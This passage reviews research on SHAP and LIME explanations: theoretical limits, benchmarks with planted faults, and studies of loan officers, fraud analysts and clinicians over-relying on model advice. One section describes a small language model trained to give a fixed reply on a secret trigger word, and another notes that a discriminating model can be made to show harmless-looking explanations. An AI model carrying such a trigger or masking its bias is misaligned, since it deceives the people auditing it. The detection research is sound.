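A harder objection is that irrelevance in this sense may be the wrong standard. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has high debt or lives in a flagged postcode. For an applicant with high debt who lives outside the flagged postcodes, location is irrelevant because she would be refused wherever she lived. But if half of applicants have high debt and half, independently, live in flagged postcodes, SHAP gives her location a value of −0.125, because living outside those postcodes usually reduces the chance of refusal. Both descriptions are correct, since SHAP measures the average effect of her location, while "irrelevant" means that her debt alone guaranteed the refusal.

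Relevance also depends on which output is being explained. If the lender in the self-employment example refuses everyone who scores above 0.50, a flagged postcode guarantees refusal for both employees and the self-employed. The postcode is therefore relevant to the applicant's refusal, even though it is irrelevant to her score.

### Replacing the game behind SHAP

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keep Shapley's formula and attribute the problem to the game SHAP applies it to, which is the rule that assigns a value to each set of features. Instead of an average score, the replacement rule assigns a set 1 if it is sufficient to determine the decision and 0 if not. A feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the self-employment example, self-employment gets 1 and the postcode gets 0.

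However, the feature scores no longer measure how much each feature matters. For the original refused applicant, neither debt nor postcode alone guarantees a score of 0.60, so each gets 0.5, although removing the postcode flag would lower her score by more. In a linear model where every feature affects the score, only the full set of features guarantees the exact score, so they all get equal shares, however different their coefficients. Analysts can avoid this by explaining the decision instead of the score, or by treating nearby scores as equal. The second option requires someone to choose how close the scores must be, much as a LIME user has to choose the kernel width.

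Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, on 11 datasets. They scored how closely the two programs agreed on the top five features, from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to 0 on images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises. The low scores elsewhere show that the choice of game matters in practice, but they don't show which program is more useful. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so its guarantees don't extend beyond that sample.

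Létoffé and colleagues quote defenders who point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in scientific discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. This addresses the citations but not the discoveries, which would count in SHAP's favour if other methods later confirmed them.

### How far the proofs reach

The results of Günther and colleagues concern a reader who has one explanation and doesn't know the model. They define an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the possible models. A bank's own validator has the model file, so only one model is possible and every explanation is uninformative by this definition. Yet the model may consist of thousands of trees that nobody can read, and a list of its most influential features could still save the validator weeks of work in understanding it, a benefit the definition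 doesn't measure.

Readers can also combine what they know. The refused applicant's explanation left one number undetermined, but a neighbour with high debt and no flag could supply it by sharing their score. If that score is 0.20, the other two must be 0.30 and 0.10, which rules out the bizarre alternative.

Real models may also be simpler than the proofs allow. Lenders usually limit the depth of their trees and require a minimum number of past cases in each leaf, so their software would never build a tree with a separate leaf for every applicant. Disclosing these limits matters because they help an outsider only if she knows about them. This argument is weaker against the work of Bilodeau and colleagues, because ordinary neural networks satisfy their assumptions and their experiments used networks trained in the usual way.

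The proofs also assume that the lender calculates the explanation honestly. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) drops that assumption. It considers an outside auditor, or a group of users, who collect decisions and explanations from a provider they don't trust and check whether these are consistent with one another. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. An applicant who has only their own letter cannot make this check.

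These theorems can't show how often the bad cases occur among real lending models, or how many faults validators miss as a result. Even if a proof shows that SHAP guarantees nothing about a certain question, SHAP may still usually answer it correctly. LIME had no guarantee either when it exposed the classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

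## Computer tests on models whose faults are known

To count how often LIME and SHAP fail, researchers need cases where the correct explanation is known. It isn't known for real lending models, as *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, points out, so researchers create their own test cases. They write the formula that generates the data, build the model by hand, or train a model on data in which they have planted a fault. Then they run the explainer and check whether it recovers what they put in.

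Even when a model's faults are known, someone has to define what counts as a correct explanation. If a tester expects each attribution to equal the drop in the score when that feature is removed, they will mark the refused applicant's SHAP values as errors, even though the software calculated them correctly.

### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each had one simple behaviour. In one network, a feature can cancel another, as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. Because the networks weren't trained, a wrong attribution can't be the result of faulty training. The researchers calculated the expected attributions by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. The table gives the average squared difference between expected and actual attributions, where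 zero is perfect.

| Behaviour of the network | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Output requires all features (AND) | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |

All three methods can explain a weighted sum. On the other networks, KernelSHAP does worse than Shapley sampling, which is odd because both estimate Shapley values. Lee and colleagues blame KernelSHAP's linear surrogate, but Lundberg and Lee proved that this surrogate gives exact Shapley values when it uses every set of features. A likelier cause is that KernelSHAP ran the model too few times, which a user can correct.

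The researchers also trained ordinary networks to imitate the same behaviours. On the cancelling features, LIME's error rose from 0.179 to 0.253 and KernelSHAP's from 0.470 to 0.574. The trained networks learned the behaviour imperfectly, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of them would have differed from the expected answer.

### The Bank of England staff experiment

That complication affects a larger experiment by Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, described in *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank's staff blog. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated, mostly weakly, in the other. The median correlation in the second was about 0.20 (ignoring signs), which they consider typical of credit-risk data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted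 sum of the features plus random noise.

On each dataset they fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network. They explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles a feature's values. They compared each method's feature ranking with the ranking implied by the true weights, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated all this 500 times.

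Every method scored close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, median scores typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. In many runs, one of the three features with the strongest true effects dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up. An analyst normally has only one dataset and one run, and so can't tell whether that run is one of the inaccurate ones.

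Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation makes it hard to see what drives a model's behaviour. But they compared the explanations with the formula that generated the data, not with the fitted models. Suppose only income affects repayment, and monthly spending closely follows income. A random forest may split on spending about as often as on income. An explainer that attributes the forest's predictions to both describes the forest correctly, but this test would count the attribution to spending as an error.

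The linear regression could have helped to separate the two causes, since anyone can read its fitted coefficients and compare them with the explanations, but the post doesn't report such a comparison. Its results are therefore strong evidence against using SHAP or LIME to learn what causes default, but weaker evidence against using them to learn what a lender's model relies on.

Part of the difficulty is that correlated features can have more than one defensible attribution, because the observational and interventional versions of SHAP divide credit differently. For tabular data, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting interventional TreeSHAP by default, and discussing the observational version when the correlation is meaningful, such as when one column is a function of another. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and explaining each group as a whole,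 but note that defining the groups can become a research task in itself. They also suggest varying the inputs and watching the output, much as Bilodeau and colleagues do.

### SHAP and LIME on simulated loan applications

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* whether explanations of a model reveal the relationships in its data. Many people assume that they do. Of 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model, and another 15% used ambiguous wording.

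The main test used 5,000 simulated loan applicants with ten features, approved or rejected by a linear rule plus noise. A neural network learned to predict the decisions with 86% accuracy. The test then checked whether LIME's and SHAP's attributions for the network's predictions on 100 applicants had the right signs, order and top features. LIME did poorly and SHAP did worse, scoring no better than random numbers on signs and order.

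Much of SHAP's failure follows from its definition. For a linear model, a SHAP value depends on the coefficient and on how far the applicant is above or below the average. If higher income helps applicants, someone with below-average income gets a negative value, which correctly explains her score but has the opposite sign to the coefficient. One simulated applicant, John, had no late payments, while the average applicant had 12, and SHAP ranked late payments as his most important feature. The researchers count that ranking as wrong because credit score has the largest coefficient, but having no late payments is a sensible reason for John's approval.

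Another of John's attributions is harder to defend, because SHAP showed his marriage counting against him even though the rule favours married applicants. His distance from the average can't explain this, so either the network had learned the wrong relationship or the SHAP estimate was inaccurate.

When Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP value by the applicant's distance from the average, the typical rank correlation with the true order rose from about 0 to about 0.6. But this correction fails for someone with exactly average income, and in their test it made the signs for marriage and for having a cosigner less accurate.

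Their other experiments suggest that much of the remaining error came from the model. They compared networks with an AUC of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99, where AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one. Explanations of the more accurate networks matched the true rule better. Explanations also matched it better for a network with two hidden nodes than for one with 100, though the two were almost equally accurate. Making the features independent helped too, as in the Bank experiment. But even at an AUC of 0.99 the explanations were imperfect, because a model can predict correctly without following the true rule.

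On 100 further datasets with independent features, LIME got the signs right only about half the time when there were more than 20 features, which seems to contradict Cickovic and Serafino. Those datasets had between 100 and 10,000 rows instead of 50,000, and the researchers scored each case's explanation separately. Cickovic and Serafino appear to have scored one ranking per model, which gives random errors more chance to average out. Ragodos and colleagues also got better results by averaging 100 LIME runs, and by greatly increasing both the kernel width and the number of copies, but averaging SHAP with LIME did not help.

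They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data and then testing those hypotheses by other means.

### Planted words that the explainers found

LIME and SHAP do better when the test is only whether they can find a planted fault. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the version that responded to the trigger most reliably, they measured how much of each method's attribution fell on that word. The share was 100% for deleting one word at a time and observing the output, 67% for Shapley sampling, 37% for LIME and 14% for KernelSHAP.

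A newer test shows where simple deletion fails. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a text-based decision model two secret trigger words, either of which is enough to produce the same decision. If a text contains both, deleting one changes almost nothing because the other still works. Across 28 texts, deletion ranked only 71% of the triggers among its top two words, compared with 89% for LIME and 100% for KernelSHAP.

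With three trigger words, LIME's figure fell to 57% and deletion's to 64%. KernelSHAP put 81% of its positive attribution on the three words, compared with 55% for LIME. KernelSHAP does better because it also tests the model with most of the words missing, when a single trigger can make a visible difference. When the researchers paired one real trigger with a decoy word that had no effect, LIME and KernelSHAP both ranked the trigger first every time.

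The same kind of redundancy arises when a lender refuses anyone with either high debt or a flagged postcode. If an applicant has both, a validator who tests one change at a time would see no effect from the postcode, but SHAP would attribute part of the refusal to it.

### Faults nobody suspects

In these tests, the researchers knew which words to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examine what happens when the tester doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one setup, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned from a striped pattern or a blurred background.

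To confirm each fault, the researchers added the signal to new images. They classed a network as faulty if the signal moved more than 85% of these images into the class associated with it, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

The tests covered six methods, but not LIME or SHAP. Four of them (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) highlight the pixels a network responds to. A fifth, TCAV, measures how much a network relies on a concept the user supplies, such as "tag". The sixth uses influence functions to find the training images that most affected a prediction.

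The pixel methods highlighted the tag whenever it was in the image. For the hand X-rays, their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the methods also highlighted the tag when explaining a sound network that ignored it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A bright patch over the tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it. None of the pixel methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

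Adebayo and colleagues imitated a tester who suspects nothing by explaining images without the tag and comparing the maps from faulty and sound networks. They conclude that the maps would not have alerted anyone. The scores support this less clearly, because for three of the four methods, similarity on the hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But a hospital with one network has no sound copy to compare it with, and a map of an image without a tag can't point to the tag.

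*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explainer and argues that some explainers may detect unknown spurious signals. But even if explanations of faulty and sound models differ measurably, a tester with only one model must still work out what is wrong with it.

The result does not apply directly to loans. In a table, the postcode has its own column, so SHAP lists it whether or not the validator suspects it. The closer parallel is a fault that no single column records, such as training a model to predict late payments when the lender cares about unpaid loans. As with the blur, no item on SHAP's list would identify that fault.

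### When explainers disagree

Outside the laboratory, practitioners have no known correct explanation to check a method against, so they often compare one method with another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what signs. All but one thought attribution sizes could not be compared between methods.

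From the interviews the researchers derived six measures. Suppose LIME lists an applicant's top three features as postcode (+), debt (+) and income (−), and KernelSHAP lists debt (+), postcode (+) and age (+). Four of the measures compare such lists:

- Feature agreement, the share of features that appear on both lists, is 2/3.
- Rank agreement, the share that also hold the same position, is 0.
- Sign agreement, the share that appear on both lists with the same sign, is 2/3.
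- Signed rank agreement, which requires the same position and sign, is 0.

The other two compare how the methods rank a set of features that the user chooses. One uses a rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that the methods put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. The methods agreed less on German credit data, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS data about criminal defendants, which has seven. They agreed even less on news texts, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP mostly agreed, sharing 95% of their top patches and giving 82% the same rank and sign. The researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

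Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. If a linear model lowers the risk score as income rises, its gradient for income is negative for everyone, but the SHAP value for income is zero for someone with average income. Both are correct, because the gradient measures how the score changes as income rises, while the SHAP value measures how far a person's income moves their score from the average prediction. Methods can also agree because they share a weakness.

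The researchers then showed another 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When participants saw a disagreement and KernelSHAP was one of the options, they chose it 67% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when looking for faults, because faults can be counterintuitive. If a classifier uses the word "Posting" to recognise atheists, a tester who prefers plausible explanations might discard the one that reveals this.

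Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them and five had no way of resolving them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

Patel's census experiment is somewhat reassuring for people who rely on feature rankings. When age bands replaced exact ages, KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its usual noise in all six versions of the test, while LIME's did so in only two. But the model's predictions and both methods' rankings barely changed.

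### Low attributions and unequal outcomes

In the loan example, interventional SHAP assigned the group label zero importance even though the lender refused only minority applicants. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a neural network trained on US census data to predict high incomes. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet the network predicted high incomes for one racial group at 56% of the rate for the other. The paper suggests that the network used features correlated with race. The study did not deliberately build this disparity into the network, and the ratio alone can't show whether it reflects a fault or real income differences between the groups. Still, a validator who looked only at race's SHAP ranking would have had no reason to investigate.

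*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes the same problem of explanations attributing influence to proxies instead of a protected characteristic. It also says explanations can be less stable for minorities, because the model has seen fewer cases like theirs. A good average score in a computer test could therefore hide poor explanations for the people most at risk of discrimination. Both the review and Galinkin warn that a discriminating model can be made to produce harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations, so an explanation supplied by an interested party doesn't prove that a model is fair.

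### From a correct list to a decision

A computer test counts a fault as found when the explanation ranks it near the top, even if no one would recognise it there and reject the model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure how people use explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the classifier was faulty, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps lowered the median to 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about spurious signals, so the maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both the warning and TCAV, which tests for a concept that someone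 has already thought to name.

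## Experiments with people who use the explanations

In Adebayo and colleagues' test, explanations made people hesitate over a faulty classifier but did not lead them to reject it. People did better in the experiments published with LIME, where the faults were easier to recognise. Both tests concern people who judge a model before its release. In experiments where people decide individual cases with a model's advice, LIME and SHAP have rarely improved the decisions.

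### Choosing a classifier and repairing it

Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which of the two versions of their Christianity and atheism text classifier would perform better in the real world. One version relied on words such as "Posting". Each worker saw six documents, along with up to six words that had influenced each classifier. The experiment had four conditions with 100 workers in each, and workers in all four were good at picking the better classifier.

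The four conditions combined two explanation methods, LIME and a simpler one that removes words until the prediction changes, with two ways of choosing the documents, at random or by submodular pick. Submodular pick repeatedly adds the document whose explanation brings in the most important words not yet shown. Workers did better with LIME than with the simpler method, and much better with submodular pick than with random documents. A validator who has time to read only 50 of 100,000 explanations also has to choose which ones to read, because a random 50 may miss a fault that affects few cases. None of the workers judged the classifiers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped.

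In the next experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it separately for each worker without the marked words, producing ten new classifiers. Five new workers did the same for each of the ten, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers. Accuracy rose on web pages that the workers never saw. A round took each worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could repair a classifier in under 11 minutes of work.

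In this experiment, explanations clearly led to prevention, because the workers knew enough about religion to see that "Posting" was irrelevant and the researchers removed the words the workers marked. By contrast, a loan officer who distrusts a postcode flag would first have to persuade someone to retrain the model.

In LIME's best-known experiment, researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to call almost any animal in snow a wolf. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

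| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The two mistakes already hinted at the role of snow, since 12 students had thought of it before they saw any explanations. The students also never judged a good classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether LIME would have reduced their trust in one.

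### Data scientists who believed the charts

Professionals did much worse on a table of data. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

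The researchers counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it. Even by this generous standard, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four noticed the problem with age, and one noticed that three different labels described the same kind of federal job. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the jump at 38 commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart showed the fault accurately, but the participant took it for a fact about income. This participant was using the interpretable model, so a model that people can read directly does not prevent this mistake.

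Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the survey, about two thirds of the ratings favoured deployment. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score on a local explanation measured, and 55% did not understand it at all.

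People who had more machine-learning experience or read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. Users of the additive model read their charts more accurately than SHAP users. Training and simpler models may therefore help. The study had no group without either tool, so it doesn't show that SHAP made anyone worse at finding faults.

### Accepting advice and deciding correctly

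People who work with a model have to judge when to follow its advice. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong. Many studies instead measure, for example, how often people accept the advice or how much they trust it, and these measures can rise while decisions get worse.

Suppose the invented lender's loan officers review 100 of the model's recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and can accept or reverse each one. The table compares their decisions without explanations to those with two hypothetical kinds of explanation, one that makes all the advice more convincing and one that exposes mistakes.

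| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 | 82 |
| Convincing explanation | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 94 | 78 |
| Revealing explanation | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 | 90 |

The convincing explanation produces the most acceptance and the fewest right decisions, so researchers who measured only acceptance would wrongly rank it best. The revealing explanation produces eight more right decisions than no explanation, with no change in total acceptance.

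More generally, let p be the probability that the model is right, a the probability that an officer accepts right advice, and b the probability that an officer accepts wrong advice. Then

share of right decisions = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The officers do better than the model alone only if

(1 − b) / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

The more accurate the model, the better a reviewer has to be at telling wrong advice from right to improve on it. If the model is right 80% of the time, the officers must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice. If it is right 95% of the time, they must do so at more than 19 times the rate.

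### Fraud analysts with LIME and SHAP

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model was uncertain about all of these purchases, and half of them were fraudulent. With only the details of the purchase, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time. When they also saw the model's risk score, this fell to 51.0%, close to guessing. Adding an explanation raised it to 59.7% with SHAP, 58.6% with LIME and 56.5% with TreeInterpreter, another method for explaining tree ensembles. Decisions took an average of 60 seconds with the purchase details alone, 45 seconds with the score added, and between 43 and 50 seconds with both the score and an explanation.

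The explanations may have undone much of the harm from the score, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the largest gain was 8.7 points.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a stricter follow-up with the same three analysts. It describes the earlier gain as significant, which the original paper does not. In the new test, only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's own data, and the analysts could pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Each of the seven conditions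 covered 500 purchases.

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is uncommon, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead estimated the revenue lost to the analysts' mistakes, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a $300 loss for approving a fraudulent $100 purchase and an $80 loss for blocking a genuine one, since the blocked customer might pay another way and would probably come back.

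| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38.4% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 38.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 40.5% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 29.9% |

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each purchase the analysts passed to a senior colleague. The score made the analysts much faster, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter made them significantly slower than the score alone. None of the three real methods significantly changed the revenue lost or the error rates, and random explanations did about as well as real ones.

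The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They noticed that the sham explanations were poor and rated the information they had received much lower. But they did not pass more purchases to a senior colleague, and their results did not change significantly.

The study has weaknesses that could hide a real benefit. It had only three analysts, who worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and sham explanations last. By the end, they may have become better at ignoring explanations. Even so, the study provides better evidence than most because it separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score.

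In a well-known experiment in favour of SHAP, by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists reviewed records of past operations to judge the risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than on their own. But Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that none of them used the model without explanations. The prediction alone could therefore account for the whole improvement.

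### Checking alerts with SHAP

A larger experiment also found no benefit from SHAP, although most of its participants were students. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked people to judge whether a model's positive predictions, or alerts, were correct. In the main test, 102 undergraduates saw ten alerts about people the model predicted would earn more than $50,000. They judged each alert first with only the model's confidence score, then with a SHAP explanation added. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. A further statistical test indicated that any true difference was smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence against a large benefit than failing to find a difference.

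A second test, with 57 participants and a model that predicted school grades, also found no significant difference. But SHAP changed what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw that SHAP gave absences a large value mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw no explanation.

The undergraduates' written reflections suggest why this did not help. When an explanation matched their intuition, they took it as evidence that the prediction was correct. When it seemed odd, they typically adjusted the model's confidence score in their heads. These reactions make sense if wrong predictions tend to come with odd explanations, but an intuitive explanation for a wrong prediction makes readers more confident in the mistake.

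### Doctors' acceptance and trust

Research on medical staff often measures only whether they accept or trust a model's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians made decisions before and after receiving advice that came alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and an explanation in clinical terms. They accepted the advice most readily when it included the clinical explanation. They rated the system's usability at an average of 60.3 out of 100 for the advice alone, 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with both explanations. The study is good evidence that clinicians prefer explanations in their own terms, but it doesn't establish that they made better decisions. Clinicians who accept more advice also accept more bad advice unless the explanation helps them recognize it.

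In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) likewise found that healthcare workers gave more weight to a system's advice when it came with an explanation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heartbeats increased their trust, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. According to the paper, this survey is not a clinical validation. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mostly considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview, but several wanted to pair it with explanations of what would change the prediction.

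Presentation alone can affect how people rate an explanation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, another attribution method, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. Most of the difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for whether they saw text or a chart, which suggests that people simply preferred text.

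### When the advice is wrong

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to give people wrong advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment that did this with 457 US clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the advice came from a deliberately biased model. The explanations were highlighted areas of chest X-rays, not LIME or SHAP attributions.

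| Advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without advice |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it gives hospitals little reason to rely on highlighted X-rays to protect against a biased model.

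Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite as they received safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, so they seemed to notice that something was wrong, but they did not look more at the explanations that came with them. How much they looked at the explanations was also unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were.

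In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to this result. The experiments covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, so the average does not rule out a benefit from explanations in particular settings.

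### How an explanation can expose a mistake

These results make sense if an explanation helps only when a wrong output looks different from a right one to the reader. The Mechanical Turk workers could tell that "Posting" was irrelevant, but most of the data scientists did not question an age of 38 because it looked like a plausible influence on income.

The refused loan applicant's explanation lists her postcode, so it could likewise help a loan officer spot an old address. But she gets the same attributions whether or not the model overestimates how often people like her default, so the officer can't find that mistake by studying them.

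Often the difference will be a matter of degree. Suppose again that 20 of the lender's 100 recommendations are wrong. If an odd-looking explanation accompanies 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, officers will see 16 odd explanations, eight for wrong recommendations and eight for right ones. A recommendation with an odd explanation then has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% overall, so officers have good reason to investigate it. If odd explanations are equally common among right and wrong recommendations, the chance stays at 20% and investigating them is no better than checking cases at random.

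The reader's beliefs also matter. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation doesn't conflict with her beliefs, even though the model itself does conflict with them. A reader who shares the model's mistake is unlikely to find its explanation odd. If a loan officer believes that people in flagged postcodes are bad risks, a large attribution for the postcode will reassure him.

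People must also think that checking the AI's answer is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. The effort and rewards of checking affected how much people over-relied on the AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. A person can check a route highlighted on a maze by following it to see whether it hits a wall, but a loan officer can't tell from a list of SHAP values whether the applicant would repay.

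Explanations can also help people use good advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors who did not specialize in reading X-rays benefited considerably from correct advice with an explanation. That could prevent missed diagnoses, but doctors who follow correct advice more readily may also be more easily misled by wrong advice.

### What the experiments leave out

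Few of the participants faced real consequences, and most had little time to learn how a model tends to fail. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they normally get regular feedback on the cases they got wrong, which the experiment did not provide. They also wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been for previous purchases, which might have helped them learn which explanations to distrust.

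Experiments can also make explanations look more useful than they would be at work. At least some of the analysts checked the values in the explanations against the purchase record, which they might not have had time to do on an ordinary day. One said the experiment was much less stressful than real reviewing because there were fewer purchases to get through.

The fraud studies also covered only purchases the model was unsure about, because the retailer automatically approved or rejected most of the others. An explanation might expose a mistake more clearly when the model is confident, but in a system like this analysts would not normally see those purchases. The model automatically rejected 3.2% of all purchases, and better explanations for analysts could not have helped any genuine customers who made them.

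## Harmful systems in practice and how their faults were found

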